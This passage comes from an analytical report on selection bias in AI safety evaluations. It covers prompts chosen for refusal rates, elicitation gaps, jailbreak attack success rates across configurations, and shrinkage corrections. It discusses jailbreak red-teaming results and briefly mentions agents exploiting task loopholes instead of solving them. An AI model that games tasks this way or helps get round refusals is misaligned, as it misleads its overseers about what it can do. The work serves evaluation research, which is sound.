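The nearest measurement comes from choosing the threshold for a safety filter. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used a model that estimates the probability that a request is harmful, and blocked requests above a threshold. They chose the best threshold on 60% of their requests, subject to refusing at most 10% of the harmless ones. On the remaining 40% of requests, the filter refused 14% of the harmless ones. Selection bias would produce a difference in this direction,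 but the held-out part contained only about 100 harmless requests, so chance alone could explain it. Choosing a threshold is also a mild test of selection bias, because neighbouring thresholds block nearly the same requests.

One accuracy result comes from a task where failures were already rare. On GSM8K, the model that Hu and Tang used with GEPA scored 95% with the original prompt. With 16 validation items, GEPA reported a gain of 6.2 points for prompts that were on average 0.9 points worse than the original. The validation score of the returned prompt was 3.6 points too high. Held-out accuracy was about 94%, so the failure rate implied by the validation score was less than half the real one, even though the bias was smaller in points than on TREC.

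Selecting the best prompt understates the failure rate by a larger proportion as the true refusal rate approaches 100%, even though the bias in percentage points shrinks. Suppose all 20 prompts in the running example had a true refusal rate of 99% instead of 95%, with independent errors. A prompt fixed in advance would refuse all 200 requests 13% of the time. The best of the 20 would do so 94% of the time, so the developer would usually report no failures. The bias can't exceed one percentage point, but it would remove nearly all of the failure rate from the report. If the prompts overlapped enough to be equivalent to three independent ones, the best prompt would still have a perfect score 35% of the time, and the average reported failure rate would be 0.45% instead of 1%.

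How much refusals overlap between system prompts is unknown. Random variation in the responses probably makes the overlap smaller than in the accuracy studies, which mostly used the model's most probable answer. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested the same harmful requests with different random seeds and temperatures (which control how random the output is) and found inconsistent refusals. This randomness makes two prompts less likely to fail on the same requests, which raises the effective number of candidates. It doesn't change the standard error at a given refusal rate if the developer collects one response per request.

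Test requests also tend to come in families written from the same template, which reduces the information they provide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that with families of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each, the variance is 1.9 times as large as for independent requests, so 200 requests provide only as much information as about 105 independent ones. If the differences between prompts cluster in the same way, selection bias grows by almost 40%, until the ceiling of 100% limits it. Even without clustering or selection, a rate estimated from a few failures is imprecise. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a response rated as more harmful than a reference answer on 4 of 328 held-out requests, and the exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

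When a rate is near 100%, it also depends heavily on who decides what counts as a failure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety benchmark with a safe rate of 94%. Most of the variance came from the remaining 6%, which were borderline responses that the language-model judges disagreed on. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and the wording of the judges' instructions for less than 0.5%. If a developer tries several judges and keeps the most lenient one, testing on new requests won't reveal the added bias, because the same judge will score those too.

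The best-of-N preprint also shows how to divide a fixed number of responses between prompts and items. On tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, the best division used almost all the responses to add items rather than prompts. The developer in the running example uses 4,000 responses to test 20 prompts. Testing four prompts on 1,000 requests each would use the same number of responses and cut the bias from 2.6 points to about 0.7.

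## Does selection make a safety claim too strong or too cautious?

The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, whatever the scores measure. Reporting it makes the model look safer than it is if the scores are refusal rates, but more dangerous than it is with the chosen prompt if they measure dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks.

Selection can make the failure rate in the running example look too low or too high. A developer who publishes the best of the 20 system prompts reports a failure rate of 2.4% on average, when the true rate is 5%. A tester who wants to expose the weakest prompt could take the same 4,000 responses and publish the prompt with the most failures. Under the binomial distribution, that prompt fails 16.1 times out of 200 on average, or 8.1%. The two reported rates differ by a factor of more than three, although all the prompts have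 the same true rate.

| What someone chooses | Published figure | Error for that choice | Safety claim about that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt with the highest refusal rate | Refusal rate | Too high | Too strong |
| Prompt that draws out the most dangerous capability | Share of dangerous tasks solved | Too high | Too cautious |
| Attack with the highest success rate | Attack success rate | Too high | Too cautious |
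| Prompt with the lowest score on dangerous tasks | Share of dangerous tasks solved | Too low | Too strong |

Few evaluators would deliberately do what the last row describes. But the same error arises if they look for faults only in runs with surprisingly high scores, and then exclude or repeat those runs.

Overly cautious errors also do harm, such as needless restrictions on a useful model. Customers may also read a capability score as a measure of usefulness, and an overstated score then makes the model look more useful than it is. Selection isn't the only reason such scores overstate usefulness. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

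### Too high and too low in one number

A score that is too high for one prompt can still be too low for the model, because the danger depends on the best prompt anyone eventually finds. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 200 dangerous tasks, the model would solve 30% of new tasks with each prompt, and the errors in the scores are independent. The highest score then averages about 36%. Suppose also that the model would solve 45% with a prompt nobody tried. A published score of 36% is then 6 points too high for the prompt that produced it and 9 points too low as an estimate of what the model can do.

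The difference splits into two parts:

published score − best reachable rate = (published score − chosen prompt's rate) − (best reachable rate − chosen prompt's rate).

The first bracket is luck, and its average is the selection bias. The second is the elicitation gap, where elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools or more computing time. A larger test reduces only the luck. With 20,000 tasks, the highest score would average 30.6%, more than 14 points below the best reachable rate. In the smaller test, luck raised the highest score and made the gap look smaller. Trying more prompts adds a little luck but may also close the gap.

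Suppose the company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves 40% of these tasks. The highest score would nearly always be below 40%, and the model would go without safeguards it needs. If the threshold were 35%, the highest score would reach it by luck more than three times in four. The company would then add the needed safeguards, even though every prompt it tested had a true success rate below the threshold.

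The two kinds of error don't cancel when a safety argument uses both a capability score and a refusal rate. Suppose harm occurs only if the model answers a harmful request and also gets the task right, and that these are independent. Multiplying the selected figures, 36% for capability and 2.4% for failure to refuse, gives harm on about 0.9% of requests. The true rates for the chosen prompts, 30% and 5%, give 1.5%. The first estimate is too low because selection raised the capability score by a fifth but cut the failure rate by about half. The untested prompt would raise the harm rate to 2.25%.

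### Average, best and combined attack rates

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how far apart such figures can be for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They ran two families of attack on small open models, PAIR with nine configurations and bijection learning with 36, using the same 100 harmful requests in every test. The combined rate is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

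| Attack family and model | Average configuration | Best configuration | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The combined rate, which counts requests on which at least one configuration succeeds, is 18 to 33 points higher than the rate for the best single configuration. With bijection learning, the best configuration succeeded on 17% of requests to Llama, but 43% were vulnerable to at least one configuration, so a defender who saw only the first figure would underestimate the risk.

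For bijection learning, the best configuration is also far above the average, and nearly all of that gap is real. On Mistral-7B, the success rates of the 36 configurations have a standard deviation of 24 points. Sampling error from testing each on 100 requests would produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points, so chance accounts for roughly 1% of the variance. The top two configurations scored 81% and 80%. Even if they were equally good and their errors were independent, choosing the higher score would overstate its success rate by only about 2 points. Shrinking the 81% most of the way toward the 16% average would therefore hide a serious weakness.

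The result for PAIR is less clear. Maple and colleagues tested three prompt templates, which reached 53%, 55% and 69% on Mistral-7B at the strongest setting, each with a standard error of nearly 5 points. If the templates were equally good and their errors independent, the best would be expected to score about 4 points above the average of the three by luck, but it scored 10 points above. Some of that lead may be luck, though the same template came first at every setting on both models.

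The combined rate has no selection bias if the tester fixes the list of configurations in advance, because nobody selects the best one. It can still mislead, because a model may answer differently when asked again, so running one configuration three times could also succeed on more requests than running it once. Maple and colleagues ran each configuration once per request, so they did not measure this effect. If the three PAIR templates had succeeded independently of each other, at least one would have worked on 93% of the requests to Mistral-7B. The observed figure was close, at 88%, which could mean that the templates expose different weaknesses or that success varies a good deal from one attempt to the next. Limiting repeated attempts helps a defender more in the second case. Grading errors also accumulate, because one false alarm among 36 responses is enough to count a request as vulnerable.

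Maple and colleagues propose publishing the combined rate along with a second measure, the gap between best and average divided by the best. This measure is 0.80 for bijection learning on Mistral-7B, but it depends heavily on which configurations are included. Six of the 36 configurations share the most effective value of one setting. They average 66%, and the measure for those six alone is 0.19. Adding configurations that never work would raise the measure without making the attack less dangerous. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to state which variants they average over and with what weights. That makes the figure interpretable, but someone still has to decide which variants to include.

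### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

Evaluators can search hard for a good prompt without biasing the final score if they search on one set of tasks and score on another. METR's March 2024 guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities use this procedure. Evaluators improve the prompts, the tools and the model's training using development tasks, then measure performance on separate test tasks. They should use the best-performing version they have. If it scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, they may have overfitted it.

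METR's guidelines guard more strictly against underestimates of a model's capability than against overestimates. When a test run fails for a trivial reason, such as a refusal on ethical grounds or a bug that cuts off the instructions, evaluators may fix the fault and repeat the run, or count it as a success, because determined users could fix the fault too. But they should not lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. In the final report, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

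Under METR's companion protocol, also published in March 2024, evaluators adjust the test score for the remaining elicitation gap (what further elicitation might achieve) before comparing the score with a risk threshold. If their safety argument requires 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, and the confidence interval includes the threshold, they must either collect more runs or treat the model as above it. Stopping as soon as the interval looks reassuring would be another way of selecting a lucky result, so the protocol requires a correction for early stopping.

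METR still keeps the two sets of tasks apart. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, on a small development set. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. They also check whether the model had enough computing budget and look for runs in which it exploited a loophole instead of solving the task. Choosing the scaffold this way doesn't inflate the test score, but the score can still be too low if none of the scaffolds they tried suits the model.

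Government institutes now give similar advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK and the US, warns that poor elicitation can cause errors in both directions, because evaluators may miss abilities the model has or overfit their prompts to the test. The network recommends three sets with no items in common: two to five items for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the items used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The document covers mainly capability tests and leaves out refusal tests, but the argument for separate items applies equally to system prompts chosen by their refusal rates.

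### Weak elicitation and small budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats underestimating dangerous capabilities as the main error to avoid. Its checklist, summarized in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), covers prompt techniques, tools and data leakage, and AISI's researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones. AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, since an expert with a large computing budget can reach a higher rate than a novice can.

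Much of AISI's recent work concerns computing budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models use far more tokens per task than evaluators usually allow. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the average success rate on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) by 11.7 points. Going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge). A larger budget added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on 12 problems. They used the same simple methods on every benchmark and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. In separate cybersecurity tests, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the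 tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

These larger scores also include some selection. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit many answers and counted the task as solved if any of them was correct. In runs where the model got no feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting any success is reasonable for an attacker breaking into a network, who can tell which attempt worked, but it overstates how well the model performs for a patient asking for medical advice, who usually can't tell which answer is right.

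Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that AI companies do too little to elicit their models' capabilities and therefore understate them. Anthropic scored its Sonnet 3.6 model at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but METR had obtained 0.51. Meta reported weak results on a set of cybersecurity tests, but other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100% by repeating the tests with better elicitation. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

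Stein-Perlman calls these examples "cherry-picked", so they can't establish how large the gap usually is. Anthropic also noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. DeepMind's change altered what was measured, because a model that solves a task on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Even so, the Meta case shows that an elicitation gap can be far larger than selection bias. Choosing the best of 20 equally good prompts on 200 independent items adds at most about 7 points. When evaluators have made only a modest effort to elicit a dangerous capability, the published score is therefore more likely to understate it than to overstate it.

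The examples are from 2025 or earlier, but AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) warns that restricted budgets still lead decision-makers to underestimate AI agents. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, which many evaluators can't afford.

### When to report a maximum and when an average

A company deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, or whether to publish its weights, needs an estimate near the maximum across prompts, because attackers can discard methods that fail and share the ones that work. Including weaker prompts also dilutes an average. If 20 prompts have a true rate of 30% and one has 45%, the average is 30.7%, and publishing only that figure would hide the most important result. AISI followed this reasoning in December 2026 when it disabled the cyber safeguards of two OpenAI models and tested them on a simulated company network. Both models compromised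 the network in every completed run. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI cautions that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment.

A maximum rises with the number of configurations tried and the computing budget, so it is hard to interpret without knowing both. METR (2026) notes that most evaluations report a score at one fixed level of spending. In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes plotting performance against computing budget instead, and wants companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic use at high budgets.

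The average over requests, measured with the system prompt the company deploys, is the right figure for forecasting how many harmful answers a product will give in ordinary use. Selection bias is most serious here because it makes the forecast too low.

The best rate for comparing attacks depends on who will use the comparison. Maple and colleagues imagine one attack with a best rate of 80% and another with a best rate of 50%. Averaged over all configurations, their rates are 16% and 40%. Someone who can test many configurations would prefer the first attack, while someone who has to pick one blindly would do better with the second. A developer repairing the model should look at the combined rate, because it includes requests that the best configuration missed.

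Selecting the test items can also make an average favour one model over another. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That 32.5-point difference is much larger than the gain from luck when choosing among 20 prompts on 200 items. But in any such comparison, if a tester keeps only attacks that succeeded against the older model, some of them will have succeeded by chance. Counting those same successes would make the older model look weaker than it is and overstate the improvement.

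## Which shrinkage corrections carry over to selected prompts?

A developer who has used all 200 requests to choose a prompt can still correct the winner's score, using the other prompts' scores to help estimate how much of its lead is luck. Suppose the model refuses 95% of the requests on average across 20 candidate prompts, the prompts' refusal rates have a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, and the winning prompt's rate is 99% (198 of 200). Depending on the correction, the winner's rate barely changes or falls by 2.4 points.

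### Corrections for coefficients

Maximum likelihood inflates coefficients by a factor α\*. This factor is below 1.01 here, so dividing the winning prompt's log-odds by it leaves the score at about 99%.

The Jeffreys-prior penalty does little more. In a regression with one indicator per prompt, it amounts to adding half a refusal and half a harmful answer to each prompt's counts, which pulls every rate slightly toward 50%. The winner's rate becomes 198.5/201, or 98.8%. Both corrections treat the winner exactly like a prompt fixed in advance, so neither removes the upward bias from selecting it.

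### The uniform shrinkage factor

Medical statisticians use a correction that comes closer. J. B. Copas worked on it in the 1980s, and in 1990 Hans van Houwelingen and Saskia le Cessie proposed a simple estimate:

(χ² − p) / χ².

Here χ² measures how much better a regression fits than one without covariates. A covariate with no effect still raises χ² by about 1 on average, so noise alone is expected to contribute about p. With 20 covariates and a χ² of 40, the factor is 0.5. The analyst multiplies every coefficient by it, then resets the intercept so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2021) explains that the ideal factor minimizes the error of predictions for new people. Unlike dividing by α\*, it therefore corrects for predictions that look extreme partly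 by luck.

For prompts, χ² can measure how much the 20 scores differ from one another, in units of noise:

χ² = Σₖ (Sₖ − average)² / σ²,

where Sₖ is the score of prompt k and σ is the standard error of one score, 1.54 points. If all the prompts were equally good, χ² would average 19, one less than the number of prompts. In the example it is 19 × 4.0/2.375, or 32, so the factor is (32 − 19)/32, or 0.41. The idea carries over because this calculation uses every prompt's score.

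The developer should apply the factor to the rates, though, not to their log-odds. Applying it to the log-odds would give the winner a rate of about 97.3%, but log-odds are much noisier near 100% than at 95%, and a uniform factor ignores this.

### Empirical Bayes and James–Stein

Empirical Bayes shrinkage arrives at the same 0.41 by a more direct route. Suppose the prompts' true rates have variance τ² around their average, and testing adds independent noise with variance σ². The scores then have variance τ² + σ², while the covariance between scores and true rates is τ², because noise is unrelated to the truth. The slope of the best line for predicting true rates from scores is the covariance divided by the variance of the scores:

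τ² / (τ² + σ²) = true variance / observed variance.

The developer can't observe the true rates but can estimate their variance, τ², by subtraction. The observed variance is 2.0² = 4.0 and the noise variance is 1.54² ≈ 2.375, so τ² is 1.625. The shrinkage factor is 1.625/4.0, or 0.41. Multiplying the winner's 4-point lead over the average by this factor leaves about 1.6 points, so its corrected refusal rate is 96.6%.

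The James–Stein estimator (1961) is closely related. The classical version shrinks estimates toward zero, but for refusal rates the average of the candidates is a more sensible target. The factor then becomes 1 − (K − 3)/χ², which is 1 − 17/32 = 0.47 in the example. With at least four candidates and independent normal noise of equal size, this version reduces the total expected squared error across candidates, whatever their true rates are. The estimate for the winner may not improve, because the guarantee covers only the total.

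| Correction | Winner's refusal rate | Failures expected in 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 10 |
| Division by α\* | 99.0% | 10 |
| Jeffreys-prior penalty | 98.8% | 12 |
| Uniform factor on log-odds | 97.3% | 27 |
| James–Stein | 96.9% | 31 |
| Empirical Bayes | 96.6% | 34 |

If every prompt has the same number of requests, shrinking the prompts' rates toward their average doesn't change their ranking, so the developer deploys the same prompt and only reports a different rate for it.

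The method also does well when all the prompts are equally good. If all 20 have a true rate of 95%, the right factor is zero. The observed variance falls below the noise variance 54% of the time, and the developer then reports the plain average. In the other cases, some of the lead due to luck remains. Under the normal approximation, the remaining overstatement averages about 0.3 points, compared with 2.9 points without a correction.

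Shrinkage performed well in tests on realistic data, but it was not always the best method. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated website experiments with 5,700 visitors and between two and ten versions of a page, using effect sizes from a commercial testing platform. With few versions, empirical Bayes shrinkage gave the lowest mean squared error for the winner, but cross-fitting, which chooses on one half of the data, scores on the other half and then swaps them, had less bias. With more versions, shrinkage matched cross-fitting on bias, but corrections based on resampling had lower squared error. Hu and Tang tested actual prompt rewrites and found that, with 16 items, shrinkage cut the average error in the winners' measured lead from 5.0 points to 0.6.

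The same approach can help estimate a language model's accuracy on individual topics when each topic has few questions. Fogliato and Akpinar (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, balanced each topic's own score against a prediction from the model's results on other topics. This substantially reduced the mean squared error and gave narrower confidence intervals that still covered the true accuracy about as often as they should. That problem doesn't involve selecting a winner, so the result supports using the approach to improve estimates in general more than to correct the highest one.

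### Does winning call for a further adjustment?

Linear shrinkage suits true rates that follow a normal distribution. Tweedie's formula, which Efron examined in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), allows any distribution of true rates, provided the noise is normal:

E[ r | S ] = S + σ² × (d/dS) log m(S).

Here r is a prompt's true rate, S its score, and m the density of scores across all prompts. The derivation takes only a few steps. The density m(S) is an average of normal curves centred on the possible true rates. Differentiating one of these curves with respect to S multiplies it by (r − S)/σ². Averaging over the true rates therefore gives

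m′(S) = m(S) × (E[ r | S ] − S) / σ²,

and rearranging gives the formula. The true rates themselves have dropped out, so the analyst only needs to know how the scores are distributed. If the scores follow a normal curve, the slope of log m at 99% is −(99 − 95)/4.0, or −1 per point. Multiplying by σ² lowers the score by 2.4 points, which gives 96.6% again.

In genetics, where one study produces a very large number of estimates, analysts can measure that slope. The procedure in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* sorts the estimates into intervals of equal width and estimates the log density from them. Twenty prompts are far too few for this, especially because the formula uses the slope at the winner's score, which is at the edge of the data and may have no other score within a point of it. A developer with 20 prompts has to assume a shape for the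 distribution, and the accuracy of the correction depends on how accurate that assumption is.

*Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends the formula to estimates with known covariates, so long and short system prompts, for instance, could have different expected rates. It also shows that using the wrong density adds a squared error of σ⁴ times the average squared error in the slope of the log density.

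If the analyst does have the right prior, meaning the distribution of true values expected before the test, a Bayesian estimate needs no separate correction for selection. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that Bayesian results are "already fully conditioned on the data". The estimate updates the prior with all the data, and those data determine which prompt won, so learning that a prompt won adds no information.

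Senn (2008) checked this with a simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*. In each run, Senn drew ten true means from a normal distribution with variance 1 and added noise with variance 4. Senn recorded a randomly chosen pair of true and observed means in 500 runs, and the pair with the highest observed mean in another 500. In theory, one fifth of any observed value should remain after shrinkage. The fitted slopes were 0.19 for the random pairs and 0.20 for the winners. An observation of a given size therefore needed the same shrinkage whether or not it had won. Winners need a larger correction on average only because their observed values are larger.

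By the same reasoning, suppose a developer knew from long experience that similar system prompts have true refusal rates around 95%, with a standard deviation of 1.27 points. A prompt that scored 99% on 200 requests would then have an estimated true refusal rate of about 96.6%, whether it was the best of 20 prompts or the only one tested.

Few developers know this much beforehand. Senn objects that a fixed prior treats the population of candidates as known, which is why the other candidates' results have no influence. He therefore considered drugs from one chemical class with an unknown class average, where the number of other drugs and their results do affect the estimate. Suppose one drug has an observed mean of 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is one half. With a fixed prior centred on zero, the estimate for the leading drug is 2. If all drugs in the class have the same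 true effect, the estimate falls to 1.6 with one other drug and to 1.0 with 99. If the class average accounts for only a fifth of the prior variance, 99 other drugs raise the estimate from 2 to 2.2.

Dawid's argument still holds with such a prior if the prior is correct, but a wrong prior leaves selection bias. Suppose the 20 prompts are all equally good, but the developer assumes that their true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. The shrinkage factor is then 0.63, and the winner's average score falls only from 97.6% to about 96.7%, so about 1.7 of the original 2.6 points of overstatement remain.

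### When the factor itself is a guess

Empirical Bayes estimates the spread instead of assuming it, and 20 scores give a poor estimate. With normally distributed scores, a 95% confidence interval for the shrinkage factor in the worked example runs from 0 to 0.72. The corrected refusal rate could therefore be between 95.0% and 97.9%, and this range leaves out the uncertainty that would remain if the factor were known. With five prompts and the same observed spread, the interval runs from 0 to 0.93, so the scores barely constrain how much to shrink. Berman and colleagues name the small number of candidates as a main weakness of the method.

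More requests per prompt help mainly by making the correction smaller. If the same 20 prompts each had 2,000 requests and the real differences stayed the same, the factor would be about 0.87, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.94.

Clinical researchers have had the same difficulty estimating shrinkage. Riley and colleagues predicted blood pressure one year ahead from seven covariates. With 262 patients, they estimated a uniform shrinkage factor of 0.94, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With a random 50 of those patients, the estimate was 0.78, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.21. Multiplying the effects by 0.43 would remove more than half of each one, while multiplying by 1.21 would enlarge them all. For ten of the 50 patients, the predicted blood pressure differed by more than 10 mmHg between the two ends of the interval.

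Riley and colleagues also simulated 500 data sets at each of ten sizes, from 100 to 1,000 people, with 20 covariates, 15 of them mostly noise. They tested uniform shrinkage and three methods that penalize large coefficients during fitting. For each fitted model, they measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions for new people are neither too extreme nor not extreme enough. In the smallest data sets, some methods produced slopes from about 0 to 5. They conclude that these methods are "more unreliable when needed most", and note that a 2020 simulation study by Van Calster and colleagues found similar results. They recommend collecting enough data for the expected shrinkage factor to be at least 0.9.

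Correcting estimates is still worthwhile because, as Riley and colleagues agree, shrinkage improves predictions on average. In simulations based on 128 cancer patients, *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* found that every shrinkage method tested gave better-calibrated predictions than maximum likelihood, even with only three to five events per covariate. A company that corrects the rates of hundreds of selected prompts can expect smaller errors overall, but a regulator looking at one corrected rate can't tell whether its shrinkage factor was too large or too small.

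### Errors that all prompts share

The basic method assumes independent errors, and *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out that Efron's empirical Bayes approach does too. Prompts tested on the same 200 requests violate this assumption, because an unusually easy set of requests raises all their scores together.

The shared part of the noise doesn't help any prompt to win, so the developer should leave it out when computing the shrinkage factor. For equally good prompts, the remaining noise variance can be computed from the item-by-item results as d/(2n), where d is the share of requests on which two prompts give different outcomes. If two prompts disagree on 4.75% of requests, half as many as independent prompts would, the noise variance is 1.19 instead of 2.375. The factor then rises from 0.41 to 0.70, and the winner's corrected rate is 97.8%.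 Ignoring the shared noise would make the predicted failure rate 3.4% instead of 2.2%.

When prompts have correlated errors, shrinking toward their average has an advantage over shrinking toward a fixed value. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (Rosenman and Hunter, 2026) describes M. E. Bock's version of James–Stein for correlated estimates, which shrinks toward zero. It is certain to beat the raw estimates if the sum of their variances is more than twice the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction where the errors vary most. For 20 equally correlated prompts, that condition fails once the correlation exceeds 0.47. Subtracting the average first removes the shared error, and the remaining differences behave like those between prompts with smaller, independent errors.

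The average still contains the shared error, however, and comparing the prompts with one another cannot reveal it. Hu and Tang saw the effect in 151 runs with 16 selection items. Shrinking each accepted gain by a factor estimated within the run removed most of the overstatement on average, but the errors for individual combinations of model and task still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

### Broken prompts and exceptional ones

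A few very bad prompts can remove most of the correction. Suppose 18 of the 20 prompts have a true refusal rate of 95%, and two faulty ones have a true rate of 70%. The best of the 18 has an observed rate of about 97.6% on average, purely by luck. But the faulty prompts raise the observed variance to around 62, so the factor is about 0.96 and the corrected rate is about 97.4%. Nearly all of the selection bias remains, because the gap between working and faulty prompts makes the true rates of the working ones appear to differ too. Hu and Tang found this pattern in their data, where occasional disastrous rewrites made the normal model overestimate how much of a winner's lead was real. Leaving out prompts with an obvious fault, such as a template that cuts off the request, solves the problem in this example.

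Shrinkage causes the opposite error when one prompt is much better than the rest. Suppose 19 prompts have a true rate of 95%, and one has a true rate of 99% and scores exactly that. The typical shrinkage factor is then about 0.26, which gives a corrected rate of 96.2%. The developer would predict 38 failures in 1,000 requests when the real number is 10. The developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the top prompt is exceptional or an ordinary one that scored well by chance, because at least one of 20 ordinary prompts would refuse 198 or more requests about 5% of the time.

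Shrinking the best prompt's result too far toward the average makes a safety claim too cautious if the result is a refusal rate, but hides the most important finding if it is an attack success rate or a dangerous capability. This risk is greatest when one success stands out from many similar failures. When the candidates differ widely, the shrinkage factor moves closer to 1, so the correction is smaller. In the jailbreak tests by Maple and colleagues, where the success rates of 36 configurations had a standard deviation of 24 points, the factor would be about 0.98, lowering the best attack's success rate from 81% to 80%.

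### Rates close to 100%

The usual formula can fail when rates are near 100%. Berman and colleagues compute a separate shrinkage factor for each candidate, using a standard error estimated from that candidate's own results. This does little harm in their simulations, which used yes-or-no outcomes with base rates between 10% and 63%. But a prompt that refuses all 200 requests has an estimated standard error of zero and a factor of 1, so the correction would leave its perfect score unchanged. The winner, at 99%, has an estimated standard error of only 0.70 points, which gives a corrected rate of 98.1% instead of 96.6%. The developer should compute the standard error from the average rate of all the prompts.

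A beta-binomial model avoids the problem by working with counts. It assumes that the true refusal rates follow a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, and that each prompt's refusals follow a binomial distribution given its true rate. After x refusals in n requests, the estimate is

(a + x) / (a + b + n).

The parameters a and b act like refusals and harmful answers from earlier requests. In the example, an average of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points correspond to about 275 earlier refusals and 14.5 earlier harmful answers. The winner's estimate is (275 + 198)/(275 + 14.5 + 200), or 96.6%, the same as before. A perfect score would shrink to 97.0%.

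The beta model therefore improves on the normal model less in the corrected rate than in the uncertainty around it. With these values of a and b, the 95% interval for the winner's failure rate runs from about 2.0% to 5.1%, and it can never include a negative rate. But the calculation still assumes that a and b are known. When the average refusal rate is 99%, 20 prompts with 200 requests each produce only about 40 failures, and the estimated spread depends on which prompts those few failures happen to occur on. A single beta distribution also fits a mixture of ordinary and broken prompts badly, so the problem with outliers remains.

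### Rates partly graded by a model

Developers often have people grade a few responses and a language model grade many more. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, combine the two kinds of grades to estimate many averages at once. Their method would suit a set of candidate prompts, where each prompt has its own average grade to estimate.

For each prompt, the method uses human grades to correct the model's grades. Suppose that with one prompt, people count 95% of the responses to 200 requests as refusals, while the model counts 97%. On 2,000 other requests, the model counts 96%. The model's rate was 2 points too high on the responses people graded, so the corrected rate is 96% − 2%, or 94%. If the two kinds of grades differ on only 2% of responses, the standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the human grades alone. The method gives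 the model's grades less weight when they are less reliable.

Less noise also reduces selection bias. Under the normal approximation, the overstatement for the best of 20 equally good prompts would fall from 2.9 points to about 2.0.

The method then shrinks each prompt's corrected rate toward the grading model's average grade for *that prompt*, which is 96% in this case. If the grading model gives an exceptional prompt high grades, shrinkage lowers that prompt's rate less. Li and Ignatiadis choose the amount of shrinkage by minimizing an unbiased estimate of the total squared error, and prove that this choice becomes optimal as the number of averages grows.

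Their formulas for a simplified normal model show how much each step could reduce the error if all the variances were known. With the worked example's figures, the typical error of a human-graded rate is 1.54 points. Shrinking the rate toward the overall average reduces the error to 0.98 points, and adding the model's grades before shrinking reduces it to 0.82. If the model's average grades also explain half of the real variance between prompts, using them as the shrinkage targets reduces the error to 0.69.

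These errors are averages over all prompts, and they may be larger for a prompt chosen by the grading model's grades. Some wordings might lead the tested model to give polite partial answers that the grading model misclassifies as refusals. Those prompts would be more likely to be selected, and shrinking toward the grading model's grades would bring back part of the error that the human grades had removed.

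## Do fresh items, repeated splits or resampling work better than shrinkage?

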